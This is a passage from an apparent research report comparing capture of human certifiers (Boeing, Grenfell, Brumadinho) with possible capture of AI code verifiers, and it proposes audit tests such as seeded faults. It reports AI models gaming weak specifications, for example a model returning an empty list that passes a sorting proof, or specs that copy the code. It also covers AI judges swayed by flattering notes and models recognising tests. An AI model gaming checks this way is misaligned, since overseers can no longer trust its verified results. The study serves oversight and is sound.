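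Other parts of the software may have no proof. The payment program takes the caller's name from a login module, and if that module accepts any password, Mallory can log in as Alice. The theorem about payments is still true, because the request reaches the payment program under Alice's name.

Developers may also change the code after the proof. An engineer could add a way for support staff to reverse mistaken payments and forget to rerun the proof. If the company still advertised the program as verified, it would be doing what Kingspan did when it sold new foam on the basis of an old test. This is much easier to prevent in software, because a computer can compare the code in use with the code that was verified and rerun the proof after every change.

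When a model writes a specification for an existing program, it may alter the program so that the two match. The proof would then apply to the altered program, not the one in use. *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes that existing methods for Java do not check for such changes.

### How often AI-written specifications are too weak

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that most research on program verification judges a specification only by whether a given program satisfies it. This rewards weak specifications, because they are easier to satisfy.

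Models can exploit the weakness. In one task from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a model had to write a program that sorted a list of numbers and removed duplicates, along with a proof. The specification, which came from an earlier benchmark and not from the model, required the result to be in order and to contain a number exactly when that number was in the original list and appeared once in the result. The model's program always returned an empty list. This met both conditions, because an empty list counts as sorted and no number is in it or appears in it once.

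In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how much verified programs guarantee. They used another group's published method to have Claude Opus 4.7 solve programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They then counted how many accepted programs had a postcondition (a statement of what must be true when the program finishes) and how many had one that referred to a separately defined specification.

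| Set of problems | Programs the verifier accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs tied to a separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1 percent | 5.3 percent | 1.9 percent |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2 percent | 9.6 percent | 2.7 percent |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2 percent | 10.6 percent | 2.3 percent |

For about nine in ten accepted programs, the verifier had checked basic properties, such as whether the program would finish, but not whether it gave the right answer. Opus may have omitted postconditions because the method's prompt included an example without one, so this does not show that it cannot write good specifications. A postcondition can also be good without referring to a separate specification, so the last column understates the number of useful ones. But a company using this method could truthfully report that 99 percent of its programs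 had passed verification, and few readers would guess that the verifier had not checked most of them for correct answers.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any program whose postconditions do not refer to the specification. That rule cannot ensure that the specification is strong enough. In their example, a program should find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a result of zero or more, so a program that always returns zero satisfies it. On two sets of Rust problems, 11 and 15 percent of the programs their system verified failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may have other causes, such as mistakes in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust. The tests may also have missed some weak specifications.

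A more important test is whether a specification can expose a program that is already wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 903 incorrect C programs that people had written for programming contests. They gave three models each program and its original requirement, without revealing that the program was wrong, and asked for a formal specification. A faithful specification should make the program fail verification, but each model produced one for only about a quarter of the programs.

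Most of the other specifications were unusable, failed for the wrong reason or were too complex to classify. The dangerous ones let the incorrect program pass, either because they were too weak to detect the mistake or because the model, misled by the program, had described the program's behavior instead of the requirement.

| Model | Specifications with valid syntax | Too weak | Misled by the program | Share that let a wrong program pass |
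|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 35 | 48 | 17 percent |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 33 | 36 | 13 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 6 | 27 | 5 percent |

GPT-5.5 did best, and newer models may do better. Wang and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have worsened the results. The totals in the last column come directly from the verifier, but the split between weak and misled specifications is less certain because the automatic classification agreed only moderately with human judgement.

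The same study shows why a developer might drift towards misled specifications without intending to. On 500 correct programs, 23 percent of specifications passed verification when the models had only the code, compared with 18 percent when they also had the requirement. Specifications that follow the requirement can be harder to prove. If a developer rewards its models for successful proofs, the models may learn to write specifications that copy the code, which will pass whether or not the code is right.

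Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, did worse at the related task of inserting checks into correct programs. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), it scored 0.63 out of 1 for writing checks that the correct program passed, but 0.26 for writing checks that rejected faulty variants.

None of these studies measured the specifications that leading AI companies use for their own software. Contest problems also come with short, fairly precise requirements that business software often lacks, so business software may be harder for models to specify.

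### Whether a proof checker can be captured

All these failures happen outside the proof checker, which will still reject an invalid proof. This is a real advantage over the certifiers in the Grenfell case.

But the review of the payment program is meant to ensure that customers' money is safe, and somebody has to judge whether the specification achieves that. Whoever writes or approves the specification is therefore also a reviewer, and can be captured. If the developer's own model does this work and nobody outside checks it, the developer has much the same freedom as Arconic had when its certifier let it decide what to assess.

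Proofs still make capture harder, because outsiders have less to read. The full payment specification takes only a few sentences, and a bank could check it without reading the program or the proof. The bank could also test the specification by submitting Mallory's program, which would not meet a good specification. Better still, the bank could write the specification itself and leave the program and proof to the developer's models. The developer could then narrow the review only by adding assumptions or leaving out modules, and the bank could ask for a list of both. This works best for small programs, because the specification of a large system may run to thousands of lines and the bank might need an AI model to read it.

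## Comparing the pathways across cases

The Gujarat auditors' failure involved a single pathway, but each of the other cases combines several. The table labels a pathway "central" if the approval would probably have gone differently without it, and "contributing" if it made the failure easier but other causes might have been enough. "Absent" means that the arrangement or the evidence rules the pathway out, and "unknown" means that there is no good evidence either way.

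| Case | Financial dependence | Employment by the developer | Schedule pressure | Information asymmetry | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Absent: Boeing paid wages, not fees | Central: unit members' concerns stayed inside Boeing | Contributing: strong deadlines, but no MCAS finding traced to them | Central: the FAA did not fully understand MCAS | Central: Boeing presented MCAS as part of speed trim |
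| Grenfell panels and insulation | Contributing: certifiers wanted to keep clients | Absent: separate organisations | Unknown | Central: manufacturers hid failed tests | Central: claims went beyond the walls and panels tested |
| PIP implants | Unknown: PIP paid, but nobody compared its audits with others | Absent: separate company | Unknown | Central: staff hid the gel | Contributing: auditors certified procedures, not implants |
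| Daihatsu cars | Absent: no outside reviewer to pay | Contributing: one department ran tests and wrote them up | Central: tests absorbed every delay | Contributing: the ministry relied on filed results | Contributing: altered cars stood in for production cars |
| Gujarat audits | Central: auditors reported differently under new terms | Absent: separate firms | Unknown | Absent: auditors could measure for themselves | Absent: the false readings were within the scope |

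These marks are judgements, and some could be one step higher or lower. For instance, Daihatsu's staff might not have cheated if another department had checked their paperwork. If so, employment would be central in that case too.

Information asymmetry and narrowing appear together in all four cases where either appears. A developer gains little by leaving a test out of its submission if the reviewer already knows the result.

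Every reviewer in the table also depended on the developer for fees or wages. But authorities usually delegate review to someone the developer pays or employs, and they did so in most certifications that went well. Dependence alone therefore cannot explain why the certifications in the table failed.

### How one pathway leads to another

The reviewer's dependence on the developer usually comes first. Boeing's unit received its authorisation years before anyone designed MCAS, and plants in Gujarat chose their auditors before the auditors took any readings. At that stage nothing has gone wrong, and the arrangement may work well for years.

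The developer then learns something unwelcome. Arconic's cassettes failed a fire test in 2004, Kingspan's new foam failed in 2007 and Celotex's first wall failed in 2014. Boeing's employees worried that a new function would bring extra certification work and pilot training. In each case the developer could have changed the product or accepted the cost, but changing what it told the reviewer or the customer was cheaper.

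A late schedule makes it more attractive to rely on an existing test result than to run a new test. A ladder company with a month to spare can send its new hinge for testing, while one with two days left is more likely to assume that the new hinge performs like the old one. Daihatsu's staff had no time and no spare car when they submitted the results from one side of a vehicle for both sides.

Narrowing a submission doesn't work if the reviewer asks for what is missing, but a reviewer that depends on the developer has less reason to ask. The British Board of Agrément certified both forms of Arconic's panel using the test result for the riveted form. It may only have been careless, but a certifier that lets clients decide what it assesses will seldom look for a second test.

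These effects multiply. Suppose a developer leaves out a failed test, the reviewer has a 20 percent chance of asking for the full record, and a reviewer who sees the failure has a 30 percent chance of refusing approval. The failed test then leads to a refusal only 6 percent of the time.

| Change | Chance of asking | Chance of refusing | Chance of stopping the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 percent | 30 percent | 6 percent |
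| Full access to records | 90 percent | 30 percent | 27 percent |
| Secure, independent pay | 20 percent | 90 percent | 18 percent |
| Both | 90 percent | 90 percent | 81 percent |

The two reforms add 21 and 12 percentage points separately, but 75 together. An authority that abandons one reform after seeing little improvement may therefore be giving up half of a combination that works. Duflo and colleagues had a similar reason to change several things at once in Gujarat.

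The pathways can combine in the same way when the verifier is an AI. A developer in a hurry gives the verifier less computation, so it opens fewer files and relies more on the author's summary. If its training rewarded comments that programmers accept, it may also fail to report a suspicion it can't prove, such as that some of the logs are missing.

### The Brumadinho dam

The pathways come from the five cases, so those cases cannot also test them. The collapse of a mining dam at Brumadinho, in south-eastern Brazil, on January 25, 2019, is a somewhat fairer test. The dam held back waste from an iron mine owned by the Brazilian company Vale. The collapse killed 270 people and two unborn babies, according to Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), which is why some accounts give 272 deaths. A few months before the collapse,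 a Brazilian subsidiary of the German certification company TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable. TÜV SÜD is separate from TÜV Rheinland, which audited PIP.

Engineers express a dam's stability as a factor of safety, which is the strength holding the slope in place divided by the force pushing it to slide. At a factor of 1 the dam is about to fail, so they require a margin above that. An inquiry found that TÜV SÜD had lowered the required minimum below the factor measured at the dam, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. TÜV SÜD had cited a scientific article for the lower figure, but the article was not meant for setting minimum factors. For example, if the minimum is 1.5 and a dam measures 1.2, its owner would normally have to strengthen it, but reducing the minimum to 1.1 lets the dam pass without being strengthened.

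Vale's own board set up this inquiry, under the former minister Ellen Gracie (Vale, 2020). An inquiry appointed by the mine's owner could be biased towards blaming the certifier, but this one also criticised Vale, whose departments tended not to tell one another about problems.

Financial dependence is the pathway that fits best. TÜV SÜD accepted a much larger consultancy contract from Vale at around the time of the audit. Such a contract raises *V*, the value of the client's future business, in the condition for when shading pays. *When commodity traders get caught*, by the Swiss campaign group Public Eye, adds that a rival firm had refused to certify the dam before Vale turned to TÜV SÜD, and that the inspectors feared losing their client. If that is accurate, the inspectors had just seen Vale replace a firm that refused.

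Information asymmetry may have contributed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission charged Vale with misleading investors and alleged that it had manipulated safety audits since 2016 (SEC (2022)). In the complaint, as quoted in a database at NYU School of Law, the SEC accused Vale of knowingly using unreliable laboratory data and concealing material information from its auditors. The case ended in March 2023 with Vale paying $55.9 million, so the allegations were never tested at trial.

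The case also involved a form of narrowing. TÜV SÜD argues that its declaration described the dam only at the time it was sent to Vale, and that the accompanying report advised against drilling, heavy machinery and detonations. The labour inspectors' accident report on gov.br examines drilling in the dam as a possible trigger of the collapse. The warning was therefore sensible, but anyone who relied on the declaration alone would have missed it. The reviewers were not Vale employees, and the role of schedule pressure is unknown.

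This fit only weakly supports the scheme, since almost any failed certification will match at least one of five broad pathways. The mismatches are more instructive. None of the pathways describes a reviewer who has the right measurement but moves the pass mark. Financial dependence can explain why a reviewer would do that, but someone looking only for hidden facts and missing components would not catch it. An AI developer could do the same by seeing the result of a safety evaluation and then raising the rate of misbehaviour it tolerates.

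The scheme also doesn't address what happens to a reviewer's warnings. TÜV SÜD's subsidiary reported problems with the dam's drainage in March 2018, and its recommendations were largely ignored, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Weeks before the collapse, Vale's chief executive received an anonymous email about "dams at their limit". A Brazilian congressional inquiry found that he told employees to identify the sender instead of investigating the claim (Insurance Journal, 2019). Better certification can't help much if the owner ignores warnings and nobody else receives them.

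Honest error may explain part of the failure. Claims Journal's *Vale Report Blames Water Level for Brazil Mining Waste Dam Disaster* (2019) reports that a technical panel appointed by Vale's lawyers found "no apparent signs of distress prior to failure". A careful inspector walking along the dam might have seen nothing wrong. But the engineers did not need to see a crack to know about the shortfall in the factor of safety, because it was a calculated result.

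### The Brumadinho court cases

As of early December 2026, no court had settled who was responsible. Agência Brasil (2026) reported in January that 15 people faced a criminal case in Brazil, four of them TÜV SÜD employees. Hearings began in February and run until May 2027, after which the judge may send the case to a jury. Agência Brasil also reported that a higher court reinstated the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, in April, bringing the number of accused to 16. The same court was due in June to consider requests from three TÜV SÜD engineers and one Vale engineer to end the proceedings (Costa, 2026, in *Brumadinho*).

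In Munich, about 1,500 claimants are seeking roughly €600 million from TÜV SÜD. Their lawyer says Brazilian staff had doubts about the dam and showed a German engineer a presentation, and that the decision to certify followed immediately. A Brazilian engineer testified on December 2 that colleagues saw the German engineer as a kind of superior (Knauth 2026, *Unfall*). TÜV SÜD has consistently disputed the claim and maintains that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time.

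The court is now examining whether the German parent company is responsible for the dam collapse in Brazil. The technical reports it commissioned had not arrived by late November (KNA (2026), in *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter*). Munich prosecutors have investigated a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide. They have brought no charges, and the time limit expires in January 2029, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* by ECCHR, a human rights group that supported the criminal complaint.

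### The layer above the reviewer

If the claimants in Munich are right, the Brazilian engineers doubted the dam's safety and someone above them made the final decision. The five pathways concern the person who makes the technical finding, but that person's superiors can also be captured, and a good finding does not help if they are.

At Boeing's request, FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists in disputes over a rudder cable and lightning protection. Boeing did not pay the managers, so neither fees nor employment explains these decisions, and the specialists had already told the managers about the problems. The House Transportation Committee considered the agency captured. However, two disputes cannot prove a lasting bias, because managers may sometimes have good reasons to overrule a specialist.

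One likely reason is that the FAA had come to depend on Boeing. An authority's main threat against a delegated reviewer is to take the work back. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 24 engineers. If each member spent a tenth of their time on FAA findings, replacing them would have taken 150 full-time engineers, more than six times as many as the office had. Managers at both Boeing and the FAA could see that the FAA would struggle to take the work back.

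The Grenfell inquiry found a different weakness in the UK Accreditation Service, which assesses whether certifiers and laboratories are competent. The service relied too heavily on the candour of the organisations it was assessing. If 10 percent of a certifier's files contain a serious mistake, an accreditor who picks ten files at random has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If the certifier picks the ten, the chance may be close to zero, and the accreditation then adds almost no independent evidence that the certifier is competent.

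The managers who can overrule an AI verifier mostly work for the developer. They decide how to train the verifier, where to set its pass mark and which of its warnings to act on. They will sometimes be right to overrule it, because AI reviewers raise false alarms. But when FAA managers overruled their specialists, the specialists could take their documents to Congress. An AI verifier usually has no way to report to anyone outside the developer, and its warnings stay in a log that the developer controls. If a manager reruns an evaluation until the warning disappears and keeps only the last run, outsiders won't know that there was a warning.

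Several outsiders could fill part of this role. The auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire and the assessors already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can criticise a verifier, but they cannot withdraw it from use or stop a release. The FRONTIER Act would put federal overseers above licensed private verifiers, though overseers who only read the verifiers' reports would repeat the accreditation service's mistake.

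A developer could also have a second model review the first. The second model would be fast enough to check every decision, but it may share the first one's errors, and the same managers would choose both.

### Cases chosen because they failed

Apart from Gujarat, these cases came to light through failures, so they cannot show how often delegated review fails, or even that depending on the developer makes a reviewer more likely to fail. Suppose developers pay the reviewer in 900 of every 1,000 certifications, and an independent body handles the other 100. If 1 percent of each group fails, nine of the ten failures will involve a reviewer paid by the developer, even though payment had no effect on the failure rate.

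The Gujarat experiment best answers the concern about picking out failures, because it assigned plants to the old or new rules at random. It shows that the terms on which reviewers work can change their findings on a large scale. It cannot show how large the effect would be among aircraft engineers, who have different professional habits and face more serious consequences if they are wrong.

Choosing cases because they failed can also make capture look rarer than it is. Daihatsu's irregularities lasted for decades until an insider reported them, and most of the cars met the standards. A captured reviewer may never be noticed if its client makes good products, so a sample of disasters overstates the average harm from capture and gives little evidence of how common it is.

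The cases document how particular reviews failed, and the Gujarat experiment confirms one of the causes, but this evidence can't be used to estimate how often delegation fails. That would require checking a random sample of approvals, including those nobody has complained about.

### The safety record of aviation

US airlines did not have more crashes in the 2010s, when delegation was heavy, which suggests that employment by the developer does not ruin technical review.

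The American record is weaker evidence about the 737 MAX than it appears. Both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines, so the American figures exclude them. Most airliners flying in those years also had designs that predated Boeing's 2009 authorisation, so their record is better evidence about the older system, in which the FAA dealt directly with individual engineers.

Accident statistics also miss many defects, because crews and mechanics often prevent a defect from causing a crash. The day before the Indonesian crash, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on the same aircraft. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. That flight counts as a success in the statistics, although the design had already failed.

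Even so, the record shows that delegation to a manufacturer's employees is not generally disastrous. It is not clear from this record whether a more independent review would have been safer still, because no comparable country certified large airliners without delegation over the same period.

### Incompetence and thin staffing

Much of what looks like capture could instead be a reviewer's limited ability to do the work. BRE could not properly check its own test report, and the FAA's office was too small to supervise Boeing's unit closely. The accidents also involved failures unrelated to any bias towards Boeing. Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair firm, had rebuilt the faulty sensor on the Indonesian aircraft. The FAA later revoked the firm's certificate, finding that it had not kept proper records or shown that it had adequate equipment and qualified staff.

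Incompetence and capture need different remedies, so it helps to tell them apart. More staff and training should fix incompetence, but ten times as many FAA specialists would not have helped if the same managers could overrule them. The clearest evidence of capture comes from reviewers who had the relevant knowledge and still gave the developer what it wanted. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported differently under the old and new rules. At Brumadinho, engineers apparently calculated that the dam fell short and then changed the method.

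Reviewers can also lack resources because they depend on the party they review. Plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors, so they could pay less than a proper audit cost by picking one who accepted the price. Giving those auditors better instruments would not have changed the kind of audit the plants wanted to buy.

This reply does not hold for every case. Negligence is enough to explain how TÜV Rheinland missed PIP's gel, and carelessness explains much of what the British Board of Agrément and BRE did. The argument for capture is strongest in Gujarat. It is plausible for parts of the FAA's dealings with Boeing, and for Brumadinho it depends heavily on evidence that the courts have not yet tested.

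## Measurements that would show whether an AI verifier is captured

A single wrong approval is almost no evidence of capture, because a careless or unlucky reviewer can make the same mistake. Detecting capture requires looking at many approvals. Suppose a verifier catches 80 percent of the faults that are quick to fix, but only 60 percent of the faults that are equally hard to detect and would delay a release. With ten faults of each kind, it would catch about eight and six, a difference that could easily be luck. With a hundred of each, it would catch about 80 and 60, and luck alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 trials.

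To detect capture, testers have to keep the work the same and change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as who wrote the code or how soon the release is. The resulting gap in verdicts matters more than the overall error rate, because a verifier may approve too much for an innocent reason, as when OpenAI accepted more missed faults in return for fewer false alarms.

### Who tunes the verifier and whose work it judges

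A developer's power to choose and tune its AI verifier is the counterpart of financial dependence in human review. Its effect can be tested by having two verifiers judge the same past changes. The developer sets up one as usual, and someone with no stake in the release sets up the other, choosing the model, the instructions and the amount of computation.

Suppose the developer's verifier and an outsider's verifier judge the same 1,000 changes and disagree on 60. If neither is more lenient, each should approve about 30 of the 60. If the developer's verifier approves 50 of them, chance is very unlikely to explain the split. Someone still has to check which verdicts were right, because the outsider's verifier may be too strict.

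A developer could weaken its verifier considerably without retraining it, by changing its prompt or reasoning effort. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 known bugs from open-source projects. People had caught half of these bugs during review and the other half only after the change had merged. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for comprehensive findings instead of only the important ones raised the share it found from 66 to 71 percent for the first half and from 49 to 54 percent for the second. Raising the reasoning effort of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from low to maximum increased the share of bugs it found from about 36 to 57 percent, at 23 times the cost.

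If both sides use the same model, this test will miss any leniency that the model learned in training. Two different models may also overlook the same faults and agree on a wrong approval.

To test whether employment biases a verifier, evaluators can change or hide who wrote the work. Khullar and colleagues did this and found that models rate their own work too generously. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) ran a similar trial. They gave AI judges two pieces of code, one better than the other, and attached misleading notes that had no bearing on which was better. They also swapped the order, so that the flattering note sometimes accompanied the worse code.

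The small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the better of two programs 61 percent of the time when the better one came first and 44 percent when it came second. When a note described the first program's author as confident and constructive, these figures became 93 and 8 percent. A note mentioning formatting and trivia in the correct answer also lowered a larger GPT-based judge's accuracy on one set of tasks from 77 to 63 percent.

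A note saying that the first program came from the judge's own model family had a much smaller effect, changing Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy by less than six percentage points on each of the study's three kinds of coding task. Khullar and colleagues also found that naming the author mattered little, so a test that changes only the name could miss a verifier's bias. A better test shows the verifier its own work twice, once as its earlier reply and once in a new conversation. Even this test cannot detect shared errors, because the verifier will miss them whoever appears to have written the code.

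### Deadlines, withheld facts and missing components

To test for schedule pressure, an auditor can compare the share of changes the verifier rejects in the week before a release with the share it rejects at quieter times. The auditor should use the release date the developer originally planned, because a rejection can delay the actual release and so fall outside the week before it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the rejection rate from 10 to 5 percent, the auditor needs about 435 reviews from each period.

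The rejection rate could also fall near the deadline because teams often stop making risky changes shortly before a release. To check whether the reviews got weaker, the auditor can rerun the verifier with plenty of computation on a sample of changes it approved near the deadline and a sample it approved earlier. If 9 percent of the late approvals become rejections, compared with 2 percent of the earlier ones, the late reviews were probably weaker. This test finds nothing if the verifier is short of computation all year, because there is no period with enough computation to compare against. It also misses cases where people overrule the verifier's rejections, unless the auditor examines those decisions separately.

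To measure information asymmetry, the auditor takes a random sample of approvals and has the verifier review them again with facts it did not have, such as failed test runs or a promise in a customer's contract. The auditor then counts how many approvals become rejections. Some would change anyway, because models vary from run to run. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents search 20 software projects for bugs. For the two models it ran repeatedly, on average only 57 and 63 percent of the findings from one run appeared in another.

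The auditor should therefore also rerun the same reviews without the new facts. If 6 of 200 approvals change on an identical rerun and 26 change with the new facts, they probably account for about 20 of the 26 changes. *HoF-Bench* (2026) used a similar design to test models on 95 known security flaws. Each model searched for every flaw four times with extra context and four times without. An automated judge scored the findings without being shown which model produced them or whether that model had the extra context.

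An auditor can add only facts they have found or been told. The test also can't measure a lack of expertise, which may be the larger problem. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the agents opened the file containing the bug in 96 percent of runs but identified the bug in only 56 percent, so only about one miss in ten came from not opening the right file.

More information can mislead a verifier. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, every model approved a faulty condition because the author claimed, in both a code comment and the description, that it worked. The auditor should therefore also test the verifier with the author's claims removed.

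An auditor can test for narrowing by listing every component of the deployed system, including settings and outside software, and comparing the list with what the verifier received. A computer can make the comparison by calculating a fingerprint of each file, which changes if the file changes. Suppose 1,080 of 1,200 components match the versions reviewed, 70 have changed since the review, and 50 never reached the verifier. The review then covered 90 percent of the deployed components, but the other 10 percent could include the login module.

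The auditor needs to take the inventory from the running system, because a developer that left a component out of the submission could leave it out of the list too. For a safety evaluation, the inventory should cover the model version, its standing instructions and the tools it can use. Even if the files match, the specification may be too weak, so the auditor has to test it separately with programs known to be wrong, such as the one that let Mallory take Alice's money.

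### Planting known faults

Testers can directly measure how many faults the verifier misses by planting known faults, which engineers call seeded faults, in ordinary-looking changes and counting how many it finds. None of the tests so far does this. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar idea from economics, a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) in which an employer randomly changes what an inspector is supposed to observe and checks whether the inspector reports it. In Gujarat they used backchecks instead, because pollution already varied randomly.

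Suppose the verifier finds all 59 of 59 seeded faults. If it really missed 5 percent of such faults, the chance of this result would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

That is below 5 percent, so the testers can reject a miss rate of 5 percent or more at the 95 percent confidence level. With 58 faults, the chance would be just above 5 percent. Ruling out smaller miss rates takes many more faults:

| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed if the verifier misses none | Faults needed if it misses one |
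|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | 93 |
| 2 percent | 149 | 236 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 473 |

Real test sets are often small. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 40 changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities at one organisation. A reviewer that caught all 40 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 7 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the testers drew the faults independently. If the 59 faults are variations on ten basic mistakes, a verifier that recognises one variation of a mistake will probably recognise the others. The test then provides little more evidence than ten independent faults would, and a perfect score on ten rules out only miss rates above 26 percent.

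Most importantly, the result applies only to faults like the ones planted. Suppose a verifier misses 0.5 percent of the planted faults because they are obvious, but 30 percent of real ones. It has a 74 percent chance of finding all 59 planted faults, and if it does, the testers would wrongly conclude that it misses fewer than 5 percent of real faults. Planting a larger number of obvious faults would make them more confident in that wrong conclusion.

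Seeded faults could easily be too simple. A quick way to create one is to change a "less than" to a "greater than", and AI agents are good at finding such mistakes. In the study by Paina and colleagues, wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 19 percent of the agents' findings but 10 percent of the bugs the projects' maintainers fixed. Code that failed to handle a supported type of input made up 8 percent of the agents' findings and 18 percent of the maintainers' fixes.

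Real faults are therefore better, but their source also matters. Claude Opus 5, the best reviewer Yang and colleagues tested, found 80 percent of the bugs that people had caught during review and 64 percent of those that people had missed. Models also did much worse on 800 bugs from a large company's private code, where a reviewer more often needed information about the project that the change did not show. A developer that tests its verifier only on faults its own reviewers once caught will probably overestimate how well the verifier finds faults.

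Planting too many faults distorts the result in the other direction. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-72B found 91 percent of the vulnerabilities in C files that had one each, but only 39 percent in files that had nine.

The testers also have to read the verifier's reasons. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes a reviewer that blocked an unsafe change because of how it displayed a secret, but missed the lack of an ownership check that made the change unsafe. If the author fixed the display, the reviewer might approve the change. Testers should also include sound changes, since a verifier that rejects everything will reject every change with a planted fault.

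A verifier that misses many planted faults may be incompetent rather than captured. To test for capture, testers could plant faults that are equally hard to detect but take different amounts of work to fix. One fault might take the developer an hour to fix, while another would require more training and a new safety evaluation. If the verifier misses more of the faults that take more work to fix, it is following the developer's interest, whatever its overall score.

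### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Two reviewers working independently can help estimate how many faults both missed. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals they trap, and the name is unrelated to reviewer capture. Software engineers began using it for inspections in 1992 (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*).

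Suppose one reviewer finds 40 faults, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60 percent. If the second reviewer also found 60 percent of all faults, there must be 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. In general, the estimated total is

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and *m* is the number both found. Together the reviewers found 46 different faults, so about four remain.

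This works only if each reviewer is no more likely to find a fault the other found than one the other missed. In practice, both tend to find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones, so the overlap *m* is too large and the estimate is too low.

Yang and colleagues started with 1,000 known bugs, so their results show the size of this error. People had caught 500 of the bugs during review. Claude Opus 5 found 398 of those and 321 of the others, or 719 in all. The formula estimates a total of 500 × 719 / 398, or about 903 bugs. People and the model together had found 821, so the formula predicts that about 82 remained, but the true number was 179. That number excludes any bugs that nobody has discovered yet.

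Two runs of the same model can be far more misleading. In the study by Paina and colleagues, a run of GPT-5.6 Luna found less than 8 percent of the bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. But 57 percent of the findings in one run also appeared in another, so the formula would estimate that each run finds 57 percent of all bugs.

Using models from different companies may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to choose the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, so a weaker model could be a more useful second reviewer. However, these judges weren't reviewing code, and a weak reviewer may find only obvious faults.

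This problem also arose in human inspections before AI. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam note in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that human inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, so the method underestimates the remaining faults. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) found in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* that the estimates were worst with fewer than four inspectors. An auditor should treat the estimate as a minimum. If it is high, the auditor has good reason to delay a release, but a low estimate is a poor reason to go ahead.

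### How testing a model differs from testing a person

Models are much easier to test repeatedly than engineers, who would recognise a change the second time they saw it. An auditor can give a model the same change a hundred times to measure how much its verdicts vary by chance before looking for bias. Claude Opus 5 cost Yang and colleagues about $3 per review, so a test with 59 seeded faults would cost less than $200, not counting the work of creating the faults.

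An AI verifier in a new conversation has no record of its last client or of what happened after it rejected a product. An auditor can therefore give it work from many developers in random order without one review affecting the next, unless the developer stores notes from earlier reviews and passes them to the verifier. A result for one model also applies to every copy with the same settings, while a test of one human reviewer shows little about that reviewer's colleagues.

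Models are harder to test because they may recognise an artificial test and be stricter than usual. The auditor can reduce this risk by placing seeded faults among real changes in the normal review queue. If a separate model asked to pick out the seeded faults does no better than chance, the verifier probably can't tell them apart from real changes either.

The developer can also retrain the verifier between the test and its use, which can change its behavior more suddenly than a human reviewer's usually changes. Yang and colleagues found that some newer models caught more bugs overall but missed some that older models had caught. A good score for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, so the auditor should repeat the test after every update and confirm that the developer is using the version that passed.

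A developer that has seen the seeded faults could also make the test useless by retraining the verifier on them, perhaps by accident. The next score would then measure only how well the verifier had learned those faults. An outsider should therefore keep the faults secret and replace them once the developer has seen them.
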